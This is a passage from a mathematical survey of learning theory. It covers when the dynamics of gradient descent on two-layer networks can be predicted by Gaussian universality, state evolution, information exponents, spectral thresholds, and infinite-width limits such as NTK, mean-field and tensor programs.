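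A single Gaussian distribution with the same covariance cannot replace such a mixture. For example, suppose each input is Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$ per entry plus a shift of $3\theta_*/d$ or $-3\theta_*/d$, with equal probability. Each feature on its own is almost exactly normal, since the shift is of order $1/d$ and the noise of order $1/\sqrt d$. The correlation between two features is also of order $1/d$. But the projection on $\theta_*$ is normal around $+3$ or $-3$, so it lies within 1 of zero for about 2% of samples, compared with 25% for a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. A neuron that aligns with $\theta_*$ has preactivations with the same two peaks.

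**General dependence.** Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, point out that matching covariances does not in general justify a Gaussian replacement, because the joint distribution of features and labels can affect the errors. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, which means minimizing the training loss.) They allow non-Gaussian features that depend on one another, and their predictions use the true joint distribution. For a fixed test input $x$, they show that the trained predictor's output over repeated draws of the training set is approximately

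$$
\langle x,\mu\rangle+\alpha Z,
$$

where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are deterministic and $Z$ is standard normal. The approximation error is small on average over $x$. Across test inputs, the first term need not be Gaussian.

Their main condition on the data is a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function of the data by a constant times the function's expected squared gradient. Coin-flip features violate this inequality but satisfy A2, so neither set of assumptions contains the other. The result describes the minimizer of a convex loss with a penalty, not the path of gradient descent on a neural network.

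**Rotationally invariant matrices.** A matrix is rotationally invariant if rotating it does not change its distribution. Gaussian matrices have this property, and so do some matrices with dependent entries. For example, let $X$ be $\sqrt\delta$ times a random $n\times d$ matrix with orthonormal columns. Each entry is nearly normal with variance $1/d$, and $X^{\mathsf T}X=\delta I$ exactly. In the noiseless regression example, gradient descent then halves every weight's error at each step, so the test error for a new input with independent entries is 0.25 after one step and 0.0625 after two. If the entries of $X$ are independent instead, the test errors are 0.375 and 0.227.

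The correct prediction for these matrices must therefore account for their singular values. According to Han, earlier work describes several statistical estimators under rotational invariance and proves universality for averages by computing moments. Finding explicit error bounds and predictions for single coordinates is an open problem.

### Smooth activations and ReLU

The derivative of the loss in the preactivations contains $\sigma'$, so any smoothness condition on the update function requires one more derivative of the activation:

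- Reeves assumes Lipschitz update functions, which requires $\sigma'$ to be Lipschitz.
- Celentano and colleagues also need the Jacobian of the loss derivative to be Lipschitz, because this Jacobian appears in their equation for the response function. This requires $\sigma''$ to be Lipschitz.
- Han and Imaizumi use a theorem whose proof expands the update function to third order, so they need four derivatives of $\sigma$.

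The hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid satisfy A4. The functions $z^2$ and $z^3-3z$ do not, since their first derivatives are unbounded, but A5 allows both as link functions.

None of these conditions allows ReLU, the widely used activation $\sigma(r)=\max(r,0)$. ReLU is Lipschitz, but gradient descent uses its derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $r=0$. When a sample's preactivation at a neuron crosses zero, its gradient contribution through that neuron suddenly appears or disappears.

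The recursion is still well defined if it accounts for the jump. Consider a single ReLU neuron with output weight 1, a standard normal preactivation $r$ and a label of 1. The loss derivative $D$ is $r-1$ for positive $r$ and zero for negative $r$. Its average slope away from the jump is 0.5. At $r=0$ it drops by 1, and the normal density there is 0.40, so the correct average derivative of $D$ is $0.5-0.4=0.1$. Reeves's regression formula gives the same value, since $\mathbb E[rD]=0.5-\mathbb E[\max(r,0)]\approx0.1$. A program that differentiates $D$ at each sampled point and averages the results would miss the jump and return 0.5.

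There is no proof that the iterates follow this recursion, but a simple estimate suggests that they usually do. If the preactivations have an error of size $\epsilon$ and their density near zero is bounded, the error moves about a fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples across the jump. The loss derivative changes by order one for each of these samples, so the root-mean-square error grows to about $\sqrt\epsilon$. Repeating this estimate at each step would give a slow rate of convergence, but the error would still vanish as $d$ grows, for any fixed number of steps. Han and Imaizumi also expect some of their results to extend to ReLU with more technical work.

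One could also try replacing ReLU with a smooth function that approaches it as $d$ grows, such as $\log(1+e^{\beta r})/\beta$ with $\beta$ increasing with $d$. This function satisfies A4 for any fixed $\beta$. At $\beta=10$ it differs from ReLU by at most 0.07, but its fourth derivative reaches 125. The constants in the theorem grow with this derivative, so $\beta$ would have to increase slowly.

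Han used this kind of smoothing for logistic regression, where each label is a sign that jumps when the projection on $\theta_*$ plus noise crosses zero. He replaced the jump with a smooth transition whose width shrinks as the dataset grows. He thereby proved that, with a strongly convex penalty, averages over the coordinates of the trained weights are universal.

The argument for ReLU works only if the preactivations are spread out near zero. If all the first-layer weights start at zero, every preactivation is exactly zero, where $\sigma'$ jumps, so the first step depends on the value the software assigns to $\sigma'(0)$. With the common choice $\sigma'(0)=0$, the first-layer weights stay at zero.

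### Initial weights and labels

The initial weights must be independent of $X$, because otherwise even the first preactivations need not be Gaussian. Suppose gradient descent on noiseless regression ($\delta=2$) starts from $X^{\mathsf T}y/\delta$, an estimate of $\theta_*$ with a test error of 0.5. One step with $\eta=0.5$ lowers the error to 0.156. Treating the starting point as independent of $X$ would give 0.188.

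This dependence causes no difficulty if computing the starting point takes only a fixed number of multiplications by $X$ and $X^{\mathsf T}$, since these can be counted as extra steps of the algorithm. Here the starting point is the result of one gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$. A spectral initialization, which uses the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, is harder to include. Computing the eigenvector by power iteration from a random start takes a number of steps that grows like $\log d$, so the theorems for a fixed number of steps do not cover it.

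Han and Imaizumi also require the largest absolute values of the initial weights, the label noise and the entries of $\theta_*$ to grow no faster than a small power of $d$. Normally distributed initial weights satisfy this easily, since the largest absolute value among ten million standard normal numbers is typically about 5.3. The initial weights don't have to be random and can, for example, form a matrix with orthogonal columns. Tensor programs, a theory of infinitely wide networks, require independent and identically distributed initial weights. The gradient-flow theorem of Celentano and colleagues places no limit on the largest weight.

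Celentano and colleagues prove the limit for multi-index labels with any fixed number of projections. The hidden vector becomes a matrix $\theta_*$ with several columns, and each weight is pulled toward all of them. Han and Imaizumi prove their theorem only for single-index labels.

The two papers also differ in the link functions they allow. Phase retrieval with squared loss satisfies A5 but not the Lipschitz condition of Celentano and colleagues, because its labels are unbounded. Their condition also excludes discontinuous labels, such as those in logistic regression, although they name it as an application. Han's result for logistic regression suggests that smoothing could extend their analysis to this case.

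| Theorem | Data | Smoothness | Starting point | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celentano and colleagues, gradient flow | Independent, identically distributed sub-Gaussian entries | Lipschitz loss derivative with Lipschitz Jacobian | Independent of $X$; histogram and second moment converge | Multi-index |
| Han, distribution of each weight | Independent sub-Gaussian entries; variances may differ | Loss with bounded second to fourth derivatives | Zero | Linear model |
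| Han and Imaizumi, all layers trained | Independent sub-Gaussian entries with equal variances | Activation with four bounded derivatives | Independent of $X$; largest entry grows slowly | Single-index; link of polynomial growth |
| Reeves, Gaussian coupling | Gaussian; correlations allowed | Lipschitz updates; may mix coordinates | Independent of $X$ | Any that keep the updates Lipschitz |
| Panahi, mean-field limit | Gaussian mixture with a covariance for each cluster | Lipschitz and differentiable updates | May depend on the labels but not on the inputs | Determined by the cluster |

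## How many steps the theory can follow, and what is learned in that time

The error bounds so far apply to a fixed number of steps as the dimension grows. Some tasks, such as phase retrieval from a random start, need more steps in higher dimension. The general bounds still hold if the number of steps grows with the dimension, but only up to about the logarithm of the dimension. Results that cover more steps rely on special properties of the loss or on many samples per feature.

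### How errors compound

If each step can multiply the existing error by a factor $L>1$, an initial error of $1/\sqrt N$ per coordinate can grow to about $L^t/\sqrt N$ after $t$ steps. With $L=2$ and $N=10^6$, that is about 1 after ten steps.

This growth really happens in the example behind Reeves's lower bound, with fixed orthogonal vectors $f_t$ of length $\sqrt N$ and now a general factor $\lambda$ in place of 2:

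$$
x_t = Af_t+\lambda x_{t-1}.
$$

A typical coordinate of $x_t$ has standard deviation close to

$$
\alpha_t=\Big(\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\lambda^{2s}\Big)^{1/2},
$$

which is $\sqrt t$ for $|\lambda|=1$ and grows like $|\lambda|^t$ for $|\lambda|>1$. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square root.) The smallest possible root-mean-square distance between $x_t$ and its Gaussian counterpart is $(\sqrt2-1)\,\alpha_t$. For $\lambda=2$ and $N=10^6$, this amounts to an error of about 1 per coordinate at step 12.

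However, the iterates grow just as fast. At step 12 a typical coordinate is about 2,400, so the relative error is 0.0004, the same as at the first step. The example therefore limits how long the absolute error can stay small, but it does not show that the relative error grows. In training, the relative error can grow too, because an error can grow while the weights stay bounded, for example near a saddle point of the loss.

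When $|\lambda|<1$, the distance stays bounded. With $\lambda=0.5$ it never exceeds 0.48, but the stability factor in Reeves's upper bound is $1.5^{t-1}$, or about 128,000 at step 30.

### How fast the number of steps may grow

| Kind of bound | Dependence on $t$ | Range of $t$ | Size at $N=10^6$ | Size at $N=10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian coupling | $c^t N^{-1/2}$ | $o(\log N)$ | 13.8 | 27.6 |
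| Averages of AMP iterates | Powers of $t!$ | $o(\log N/\log\log N)$ | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Universality for each coordinate | $(C\log N)^{ct^3}N^{-1/2}$ | Well below $(\log N/\log\log N)^{1/3}$ | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian prediction for each coordinate | $(C\log N)^{ct^5}N^{-1/c^t}$ | At most of order $\log\log N$ | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The last two columns evaluate the expressions in the third column without their unknown constants, so they show how slowly the ranges grow, not how many steps the theory can follow.

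Reeves's coupling bound allows $o(\log N)$ steps if the Lipschitz constants stay bounded and the noise covariance $\Sigma$ does not become singular too quickly. For AMP, the Onsager correction may contain up to $t-1$ earlier terms, so its Lipschitz constant can grow like $\sqrt t$. This reduces the range to about $\log N/\log\log N$, unless each function uses only a fixed number of past iterates. A gradient step uses only the latest weights, but the drift in its limiting process depends on all earlier steps, so assuming that the drift has a bounded Lipschitz constant is a real restriction for gradient descent.

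Rush and Venkataramanan's result for AMP in regression covers $t = o(\log N/\log\log N)$ steps, where $N$ is the number of samples. The limit comes from the powers of $t!$ in their bound, since $\log t!$ grows like $t\log t$.

Han proved the two entrywise bounds. Universality holds for more steps than the Gaussian prediction does, which is useful for convex problems. For least squares with a sufficiently regular penalty, every coordinate of proximal gradient descent is within about $\log N\,(1-\epsilon)^t$ of the minimizer after $t$ steps, for some $\epsilon>0$. Somewhat more than $\log\log N$ steps make this error small. Han uses this to prove that the distribution of each coordinate of the minimizer is also universal.

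### Why convergence worsens the bound

Reeves's bound gets worse as successive iterates become alike, because $\Sigma$ becomes nearly singular. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at most the variance of the part of the latest noise that the earlier noise does not determine, and that variance shrinks. The stopping rule of Rush and Venkataramanan avoids this problem.

This happens quickly in the noiseless regression example with $\delta=2$ and $\eta=0.5$. The part of the preactivation noise $w^t$ that $w^0,\dots,w^{t-1}$ do not determine has variance exactly $8^{-t}$, which follows from the orthogonal polynomials of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The condition number is therefore at least $8^t$, which exceeds a billion after ten steps. Reeves's bound contains the condition number to the power $3/2$, and this factor alone exceeds $\sqrt N=1000$ after three steps.

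Since $\log 8^t$ is proportional to $t$, the permitted number of steps here is still of order $\log N$, but with a much smaller constant. Reeves points out that fast convergence also reduces the need for a long run, because a fixed number of steps is then enough to get within any chosen distance of the fixed point.

### The information exponent

With fresh data at every step, the difficulty of finding the hidden direction depends on a number called the information exponent, introduced by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. It uses the Hermite polynomials

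$$
\mathrm{He}_1(z)=z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2(z)=z^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3(z)=z^3-3z,\quad \mathrm{He}_4(z)=z^4-6z^2+3,
$$

and so on, which are uncorrelated under a standard normal distribution. The information exponent of a link function $\varphi$ is

$$
k=\min\big\{j\ge1:\ \mathbb E[\varphi(G)\,\mathrm{He}_j(G)]\neq0\big\},\qquad G\sim N(0,1).
$$

It is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent, 2 for phase retrieval and 3 for the cubic $z^3-3z$.

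A random starting point has a normalized overlap $m$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta_*$. For a typical activation, the population gradient pulls the neuron toward $\theta_*$ with a strength proportional to $m^{k-1}$. For $k=1$ the pull is present from the start. For $k=2$ it is proportional to the overlap, which therefore grows exponentially. For $k\ge3$ the initial pull is so weak that the number of steps in the search grows as a power of $d$. Training with one sample per step must also use small steps, because the noise from single samples would otherwise overwhelm such a small overlap.

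Reaching a clear overlap takes on the order of $d$ samples for $k=1$, $d\log d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ for $k\ge3$. At $d=1000$, $d^{k-1}$ is a million for $k=3$ and a billion for $k=4$. Once the overlap is clear, the descent is fast. Ben Arous and colleagues found that the initial search uses almost all of the data, except in the simplest tasks.

Smoothing the loss lowers the requirement to about $d^{k/2}$ for $k\ge2$. Abbe and co-authors conjectured in 2023 that reusing data could not reduce it further.

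### How reused data reveals a direction in two steps

Dandi and colleagues disproved this conjecture in their 2024 paper on reusing batches. For many link functions with a high information exponent, two gradient steps on the same batch are enough when the number of samples is proportional to $d$.

Take a single neuron with output weight $a$, and suppose that its output is small compared with the labels. (The paper starts with pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is exactly zero.) The loss derivative is then $D^t\approx-a\,y\,\sigma'(R^t)$, where $R^t$ is the preactivation of a typical training sample. As long as the weights have no overlap with the hidden direction, one gradient step adds

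$$
\eta a\;\mathbb E\big[y\,\sigma'(R^t)\,w^*\big]\,\Theta_*
$$

to a typical weight, where $w^*$ is the sample's projection on $\theta_*$. At the first step, $R^0=w^0$ is independent of $w^*$, so the expectation is $\mathbb E[\sigma'(w^0)]\,\mathbb E[y\,w^*]$. This is zero whenever the information exponent is above 1.

The first step still adds each training sample's own contribution to its preactivation, so

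$$
R^1=w^1+c\,y\,\sigma'(w^0),\qquad c=\frac{\eta a}{\delta}.
$$

The preactivation now depends on the label, even though the weights have no overlap with $\theta_*$. Dandi and colleagues call this "hidden progress". Expanding $\sigma'(R^1)$ for small $c$ gives the pull at the second step:

$$
\mathbb E\big[y\,\sigma'(R^1)\,w^*\big]\approx c\,\mathbb E[y^2w^*]\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(w^0)\sigma''(w^1)\big]+\frac{c^2}{2}\,\mathbb E[y^3w^*]\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(w^0)^2\sigma'''(w^1)\big].
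$$

For noiseless labels $y=(w^*)^3-3w^*$, the averages of $y\,w^*$ and $y^2w^*$ are zero, but the average of $y^3w^*$ is 324. The pull is therefore $162\,c^2$ times an average that depends only on the activation and is generally not zero. With a fresh batch, $R^1$ would equal $w^1$ and the whole expression would be zero.

Reusing the batch thus lets the gradient use correlations between the hidden projection and powers of the label. The constant $c$ is proportional to $1/\delta$, so at a fixed step size the effect weakens as the number of samples per feature grows.

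By the theorem, two steps are enough to learn every direction whose projection correlates with some polynomial of the label. This holds for suitable values of the step size and weight decay and for almost every choice of the output weights. The activation must be analytic with nonzero derivatives of every order at zero, which excludes the hyperbolic tangent. A condition of this kind is needed because, for an odd activation, the average of $\sigma'(w^0)\sigma''(w^1)$ is zero, so the $y^2$ term in the expansion vanishes. The condition also excludes ReLU, although the networks in the simulations used ReLU and still learned the cubic target.

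When the label depends on several hidden projections, one-pass training can learn some of them in sequence. If the label is $z_1+z_1z_2$, for example, the first step finds $z_1$. Once the network has learned $z_1$, the label is linear in $z_2$, so the next step finds $z_2$. Dandi and colleagues also tested a target with two projections that one-pass training did not learn in sequence. One-pass training and gradient descent on a reused batch both found one direction at the first step, but only gradient descent on the reused batch found the other, at the second step.

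Dandi and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may matter even for one-pass training on real data, because real datasets contain many similar samples. This is plausible, but the theorem covers only independent Gaussian inputs.

### Directions that no fixed number of steps can find

This mechanism fails when the link function is even, as in phase retrieval, because the pull stays at zero. In simulations with $d=5000$, $n=3d$ and the target $z^4-6z^2+3$, neither fresh nor reused batches produced any overlap with $\theta_*$.

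Other symmetries have the same effect. If the label is $g(z_1)+g(z_2)$, exchanging the two projections leaves it unchanged. The network can then learn the direction of $z_1+z_2$ in a fixed number of steps, but not that of $z_1-z_2$, so it cannot separate the two projections. If the label is $z_1z_2z_3$, flipping the signs of any two projections leaves it unchanged, and the network cannot learn any of the three directions in that time.

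Montanari and Wang define a general hard subspace, the largest set of hidden directions whose projections have mean zero conditional on the label and all the other hidden projections. They prove that after any fixed number of steps the weights have no overlap with this subspace in the limit, and that applying a function to each feature's weight history does not help. Dandi and colleagues had proved such a result only when all hidden directions are hard. The weights still change during this time, but along the hard directions they only overfit the training data.

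### Learning in about log d steps

Finding a hard direction means amplifying the random overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$ that is present at the start. The optimal AMP algorithm shows how long this takes. For noiseless phase retrieval, linearizing the recursion behind the lower bound for first-order methods gives

$$
Q_{t+1}\approx2\delta\,Q_t,
$$

where $Q_t$ is the squared normalized overlap with $\theta_*$. It grows only if $\delta>1/2$. Starting from $Q_0\approx1/d$, it reaches order one after about $\log d/\log(2\delta)$ iterations. At $d=10^6$ this is about 20 iterations for $\delta=1$ and about 76 for $\delta=0.6$.

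This calculation is heuristic, because the initial overlap is no larger than the usual finite-sample error of state evolution. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (2024) avoids this problem by analysing AMP with some side information about the hidden directions and letting the amount go to zero. Montanari and Wang note that this gives a threshold $\delta_{\rm alg}$ for certain multi-index models, but that nobody has proved it predicts what happens without side information. For noiseless phase retrieval, $\delta_{\rm alg}=1/2$.

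Gradient descent needs considerably more data. According to Montanari and Wang, it first learns the easy directions in a fixed number of steps and approaches a point where the gradient is small. What happens next depends on the curvature of the training loss there. For a single neuron, the relevant matrix is

$$
H^t=\frac1\delta\sum_{i=1}^nG_i^t\,x_ix_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad G_i^t=\frac{\partial D}{\partial r}(r_i^t;y_i).
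$$

If $H^t$ has a negative eigenvalue $-\kappa$, each step multiplies a small displacement along its eigenvector by $1+\eta\kappa$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.1$, a displacement of $1/\sqrt d$ grows to order one after about 87 steps at $d=5000$ and 142 steps at $d=10^6$.

State evolution supplies the joint distribution of the curvature $G$ and the projection $w^*$ at any fixed step, and this is enough to find the eigenvalue. Most eigenvalues of $H^t$ form a continuous bulk, as if the $G_i^t$ were independent of the inputs. In a single-index model with a hard direction, an isolated eigenvalue $h$ below this bulk and below zero solves

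$$
h=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\delta\,G\,(w^*)^2}{\delta+G\,s(h)}\right],\qquad\text{where}\qquad h+\frac1{s(h)}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\delta\,G}{\delta+G\,s(h)}\right].
$$

If $G$ and $w^*$ were independent, the right-hand sides would be equal, since $(w^*)^2$ has mean 1. This would require $1/s(h)=0$, so there would be no isolated eigenvalue. An isolated eigenvalue therefore requires the curvature to depend on the size of the hidden projection. For very large $\delta$, the solution approaches $\mathbb E[G(w^*)^2]$, the curvature of the expected loss along $\theta_*$.

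Montanari and Wang prove that this eigenvalue appears when $\delta$ exceeds a threshold, and that its eigenvector then clearly overlaps with the hidden direction. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors do. The threshold depends on $t$ and converges to $\delta_{\rm NN}$ as $t$ grows, assuming that the preactivations in state evolution also converge. The theorems need a loss with bounded first and second derivatives, such as a smoothed Huber loss, although the squared loss is allowed if the labels and the activation are bounded. Without such conditions, the bulk could extend to minus infinity and hide the isolated eigenvalue.

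For noiseless phase retrieval with a single neuron and the smooth GeLU activation, $\delta_{\rm NN}$ is about 6.0, twelve times $\delta_{\rm alg}$. In simulations with $d$ from 1,000 to 4,000 and 60 runs per setting, gradient descent from a random start began to succeed close to the predicted value. It needed about one fifth as many samples from an optimal spectral starting point.

The threshold also explains why, in the earlier run with $\delta=17.5$, the neuron overfitted before it aligned with $\theta_*$. Gradient descent could not find the hard direction at first, so it fitted the training data in other ways until the growing displacement dominated. Closer to the threshold, the isolated eigenvalue is less separated from the bulk, so the displacement takes longer to dominate.

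The eigenvalue results are theorems, but the link to learning after about $\log d$ steps is a hypothesis, which the simulations support well in this example. A proof would have to track deviations of size $1/\sqrt d$ from the state evolution path until they reach order one, and none of the general error bounds is precise enough for that.

### Following gradient descent to convergence

In his 2025 paper on long-time dynamics, Han follows gradient descent this far, but with many samples per feature. The labels may be any sufficiently smooth function of one projection and noise, and the loss depends on a single preactivation, so there are no hidden layers. The entries of $X$ are independent and sub-Gaussian. The loss derivative must be four times differentiable, and its derivatives may grow polynomially, so the theory covers phase retrieval with the squared loss.

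When $\delta$ is large, the weights stay close to a deterministic path $\bar\theta^t$, given by population gradient descent for Gaussian inputs from the same initial weights. The bound mentioned earlier limits their distance from this path, divided by $\sqrt d$, to about $M_t/\sqrt{\min(d,\delta)}$, up to powers of $\log d$.

The error comes from two approximations. Replacing averages over the dataset with expectations adds about $1/\sqrt\delta$, and replacing the true input distribution with a Gaussian adds about $1/\sqrt d$. The factor $M_t$ measures how much later steps amplify these errors.

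In general, $M_t$ can grow exponentially, so the bound is useful for up to a small multiple of $\log\min(d,\delta)$ steps. Han considers a logarithmic range the best possible without further assumptions, because non-convex gradient descent may diverge soon afterwards.

The theory can follow far more steps if the deterministic path converges. Han assumes that $\theta_*$ is a stationary point of the path and that, after an initial search phase, the average curvature between the path and $\theta_*$ stays above a positive constant. Each step then shrinks the distance to $\theta_*$ and damps earlier errors. The search phase may last up to $(\log d)^{100}$ steps, provided it does not amplify errors too much. Under these conditions, the bound holds with high probability for all $t\le n^{100}$, and its only amplification comes from the search phase. All the conditions concern the deterministic path,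 so one can check them without analysing the random dataset.

These conditions hold for small step sizes and nearly centred noise if a neuron's activation equals the link function and its slope is never zero, as with the sigmoid. The distance to $\theta_*$ then shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches the statistical error, which is of order $1/\sqrt{\min(d,\delta)}$ up to logarithmic factors.

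Phase retrieval has a long search phase. Let $\alpha_t$ now be the component of $\bar\theta^t/\sqrt d$ along $\theta_*$ and $\beta_t$ the length of the rest. If the noise averages to zero,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\alpha_{t+1}&=\big[1-6\eta(\alpha_t^2+\beta_t^2-1)\big]\alpha_t,\\
\beta_{t+1}&=\big[1-6\eta(\alpha_t^2+\beta_t^2-\tfrac13)\big]\beta_t .
\end{aligned}
$$

From a random start, $\alpha_0$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ in absolute value and $\beta_0$ is about 1. Within a fixed number of steps, $\beta_t$ falls to about $1/\sqrt3$. The component $\alpha_t$ then grows by a factor of $1+4\eta$ per step, so it takes about 20 steps to reach order 1 when $\eta=0.1$ and $d=10^6$. After that, $\beta_t$ shrinks toward zero and the weights converge to $\theta_*$ or $-\theta_*$.

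During the search, an error caused by the data can grow at the same rate as $\alpha_t$, by a total factor of about $\sqrt d$. An initial error of $1/\sqrt\delta$ then stays small only if $\delta$ is much larger than $d$, which means more than $d^2$ samples. Errors from non-Gaussian inputs start at about $1/\sqrt d$, so they would reach order one. Han avoids this by assuming that the third moments of the entries are zero, like those of a Gaussian. For Gaussian inputs, Chen and co-authors had already shown that $\delta$ only needs to exceed a power of $\log d$.

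Simulations suggest that these restrictions are more than artifacts of the proof. Han compared randomly initialized phase retrieval on 3,000 samples with Gaussian inputs, coin flips, and centred exponential variables, whose third moment is not zero. At $d=50$, coin flips converged like Gaussian inputs, but exponential variables did not. At $d=100$ and $d=150$, both differed from the Gaussian case. Universality, which holds for any fixed number of steps, can therefore fail during a search of about $\log d$ steps. Han conjectures that whether it holds depends on the input distribution whenever $\delta$ is large but well below $d$. For a fixed $\delta$, finding conditions under which state evolution stays accurate over such long runs is an open problem.

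## Networks whose width also grows

For a network with $q$ neurons, state evolution uses $q\times q$ matrices for every pair of steps, and the constants in its error bounds depend on $q$. If the width grows with $n$ and $d$, these matrices grow too, and the fixed-width theorems no longer guarantee that state evolution is accurate. Theories of wide networks therefore take limits in a different order, which can change the predicted training and test errors.

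### Why the order of the limits matters

A two-layer network has about $qd$ first-layer weights, so the number of samples per weight is

$$
\alpha=\frac{n}{qd}=\frac{\delta}{q}.
$$

If $q$ grows at fixed $\delta$, the network eventually has far more weights than samples. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed instead requires $n$ to grow like $qd$. Most infinite-width theories fix the dataset, and therefore $n$ and $d$, while $q$ goes to infinity.

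The number of steps also matters. Suppose that the labels are pure noise of variance $\tau^2$, that $\alpha$ is fixed below 1, and that the output weights start at a size independent of $q$. According to the equations of Montanari and Urbani, the training error at any fixed time stays at $\tau^2$ as $q\to\infty$. But a network of fixed width trained to convergence memorizes the labels, and its training error goes to zero. A theory that takes the width limit before letting $t$ grow would not capture this memorization.

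### The neural tangent kernel and the mean-field limit

For a wide network, one has to scale the sum over neurons. Dividing it by $\sqrt q$ leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and co-authors introduced in 2018. With random output weights of order one, a coordinated change of about $1/\sqrt q$ in every preactivation changes the network's output by order one. Each neuron therefore barely moves, and the output is almost linear in the change of the weights. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the prediction at an input $x$ follows

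$$
\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK(x,x_i)\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_Wf(x),\nabla_Wf(x')\big\rangle .
$$

In the limit, the kernel $K$ is deterministic and stays fixed during training. This theory describes the whole training path for a given dataset, at any depth, and explains why sufficiently wide networks can reach zero training error. It does not capture feature learning, because the network only reweights the features it had at initialization. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) computed the NTK limit of Word2Vec, a method that learns vectors for words, and found that the vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random.

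The mean-field limit divides the sum by $q$ instead. Neurons then have to move by order one to change the output, and the learning rate has to grow with $q$ to make this happen in a fixed number of steps. The output is an average over neurons, so only the distribution of their weights matters. If step $t$ uses one sample $(x_t,y_t)$, the limit for the squared loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t(x)&=\mathbb E\big[a_t\,\sigma(\langle w_t,x\rangle)\big],\qquad \chi_t=f_t(x_t)-y_t,\\
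a_{t+1}&=a_t-\chi_t\,\sigma(\langle w_t,x_t\rangle),\\
w_{t+1}&=w_t-\chi_t\,a_t\,\sigma'(\langle w_t,x_t\rangle)\,x_t ,
\end{aligned}
$$

with the learning rate absorbed into the scaling. The expectation is over the initial weights of a random neuron, which interacts with the others only through the error $\chi_t$. In continuous time, the distribution of neurons follows a partial differential equation. This limit keeps feature learning and, under some conditions, guarantees convergence to a global minimum. But it loses the fluctuations of individual neurons, and the equation has $d+1$ dimensions, so solving it numerically is hard for large $d$ unless the problem has symmetries.

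Yang and Hu studied which other limits are possible when the weights, their initial sizes and the learning rate scale with different powers of $q$. If training neither blows up nor leaves the network's function unchanged, the limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. PyTorch's default scaling gives a kernel limit, because its learning rate has to shrink like $1/q$ to keep training stable. They proposed a scaling called μP, in which every layer changes as much as stability allows. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field limit. Their results cover a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows.

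### Tensor programs and their kinship with state evolution

A network with two hidden layers contains a $q\times q$ matrix $B$ of initial weights, which we take to be independent Gaussians with variance $1/q$. The forward pass multiplies activations by $B$, and the backward pass multiplies gradients by $B^{\mathsf T}$. After one training step the activations depend on $B$, so multiplying them by $B$ again no longer gives a Gaussian vector.

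This is the difficulty that state evolution solves for a reused data matrix. Tensor programs solve it in almost the same way. A tensor program writes training as a sequence of multiplications by random matrices and functions that act on each coordinate. It then assigns to every vector a random variable that describes a typical coordinate, which here means a typical neuron. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) splits the variable for a matrix product into a Gaussian part and a correction. If $h_t$ is the current activation vector and $B^{\mathsf T}$ has already multiplied the gradient vectors $g_s$, the rule is

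$$
Bh_t\;\longrightarrow\;Z_t+\sum_s\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial Z'_s}\right]g_s .
$$

Here $Z_t$ is Gaussian with covariances $\mathbb E[h_sh_t]$, and $Z'_s$ is the Gaussian part of $B^{\mathsf T}g_s$. The formula for a training sample's preactivation has the same form, with the data matrix replacing $B$, the network's weights replacing activations, and loss derivatives replacing gradients.

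For example, if $g$ is independent of $B$, the correction in $BB^{\mathsf T}g$ is $g$, just as the second step of power iteration added the all-ones vector. Yang and Hu isolate this correction by replacing $B^{\mathsf T}$ in the backward pass with an independent matrix, which makes the products Gaussian with no correction. They compare the matrix in ordinary training to the one in asymmetric message passing, where one also has to track the correlation between a matrix and its transpose. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) also uses the method to give new proofs of the semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws, the eigenvalue distributions that the earlier checks of state evolution relied on.

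Tensor programs require random initial weights but work for any fixed dataset, including photographs or text, whereas the GFOM approach requires random data but not random initial weights. Tensor programs therefore cover feature learning, depth and realistic inputs, but not the proportional regime. They predict the trained function for a given dataset and do not give a general formula for how its test error depends on $n/d$.

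When depth also grows, the order of limits matters again. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) takes the width to infinity first, and then the depth.

### The infinite-width theory of Bordelon and Pehlevan

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derive the same limit with a method from physics. They write the average over random initial weights as an integral and keep only the values that dominate it as $q\to\infty$. The derivation is heuristic, but when their parameter $\gamma_0$ is 1 and time is discrete, it gives the same process as the rigorous derivation with tensor programs.

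The theory describes each layer by two kernels. One contains the average products of the activations for every pair of samples and times, and the other contains the same averages for the gradients. Let $h_i(t)$ be a typical neuron's preactivation on sample $i$, and $g_i(t)$ its rescaled gradient. Then

$$
h_i(t)=u_i(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_{k=1}^n\big[A_{ik}(t,s)+\Delta_k(s)\,\Phi_{ik}(t,s)\big]\,g_k(s)\,ds .
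$$

The Gaussian process $u$ has covariance $\Phi$, the activation kernel of the layer below, and $\Delta_k$ is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on sample $k$. The term with $\Phi$ comes from weight changes during training. The term with $A$ corrects for using both the initial matrix and its transpose, so it has the same role as a response function in the DMFT equations for random data. A second equation of this form describes the gradients.

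Increasing the parameter $\gamma_0$ strengthens feature learning. At $\gamma_0=0$, the NTK limit, the preactivations are Gaussian and the kernels stay fixed.

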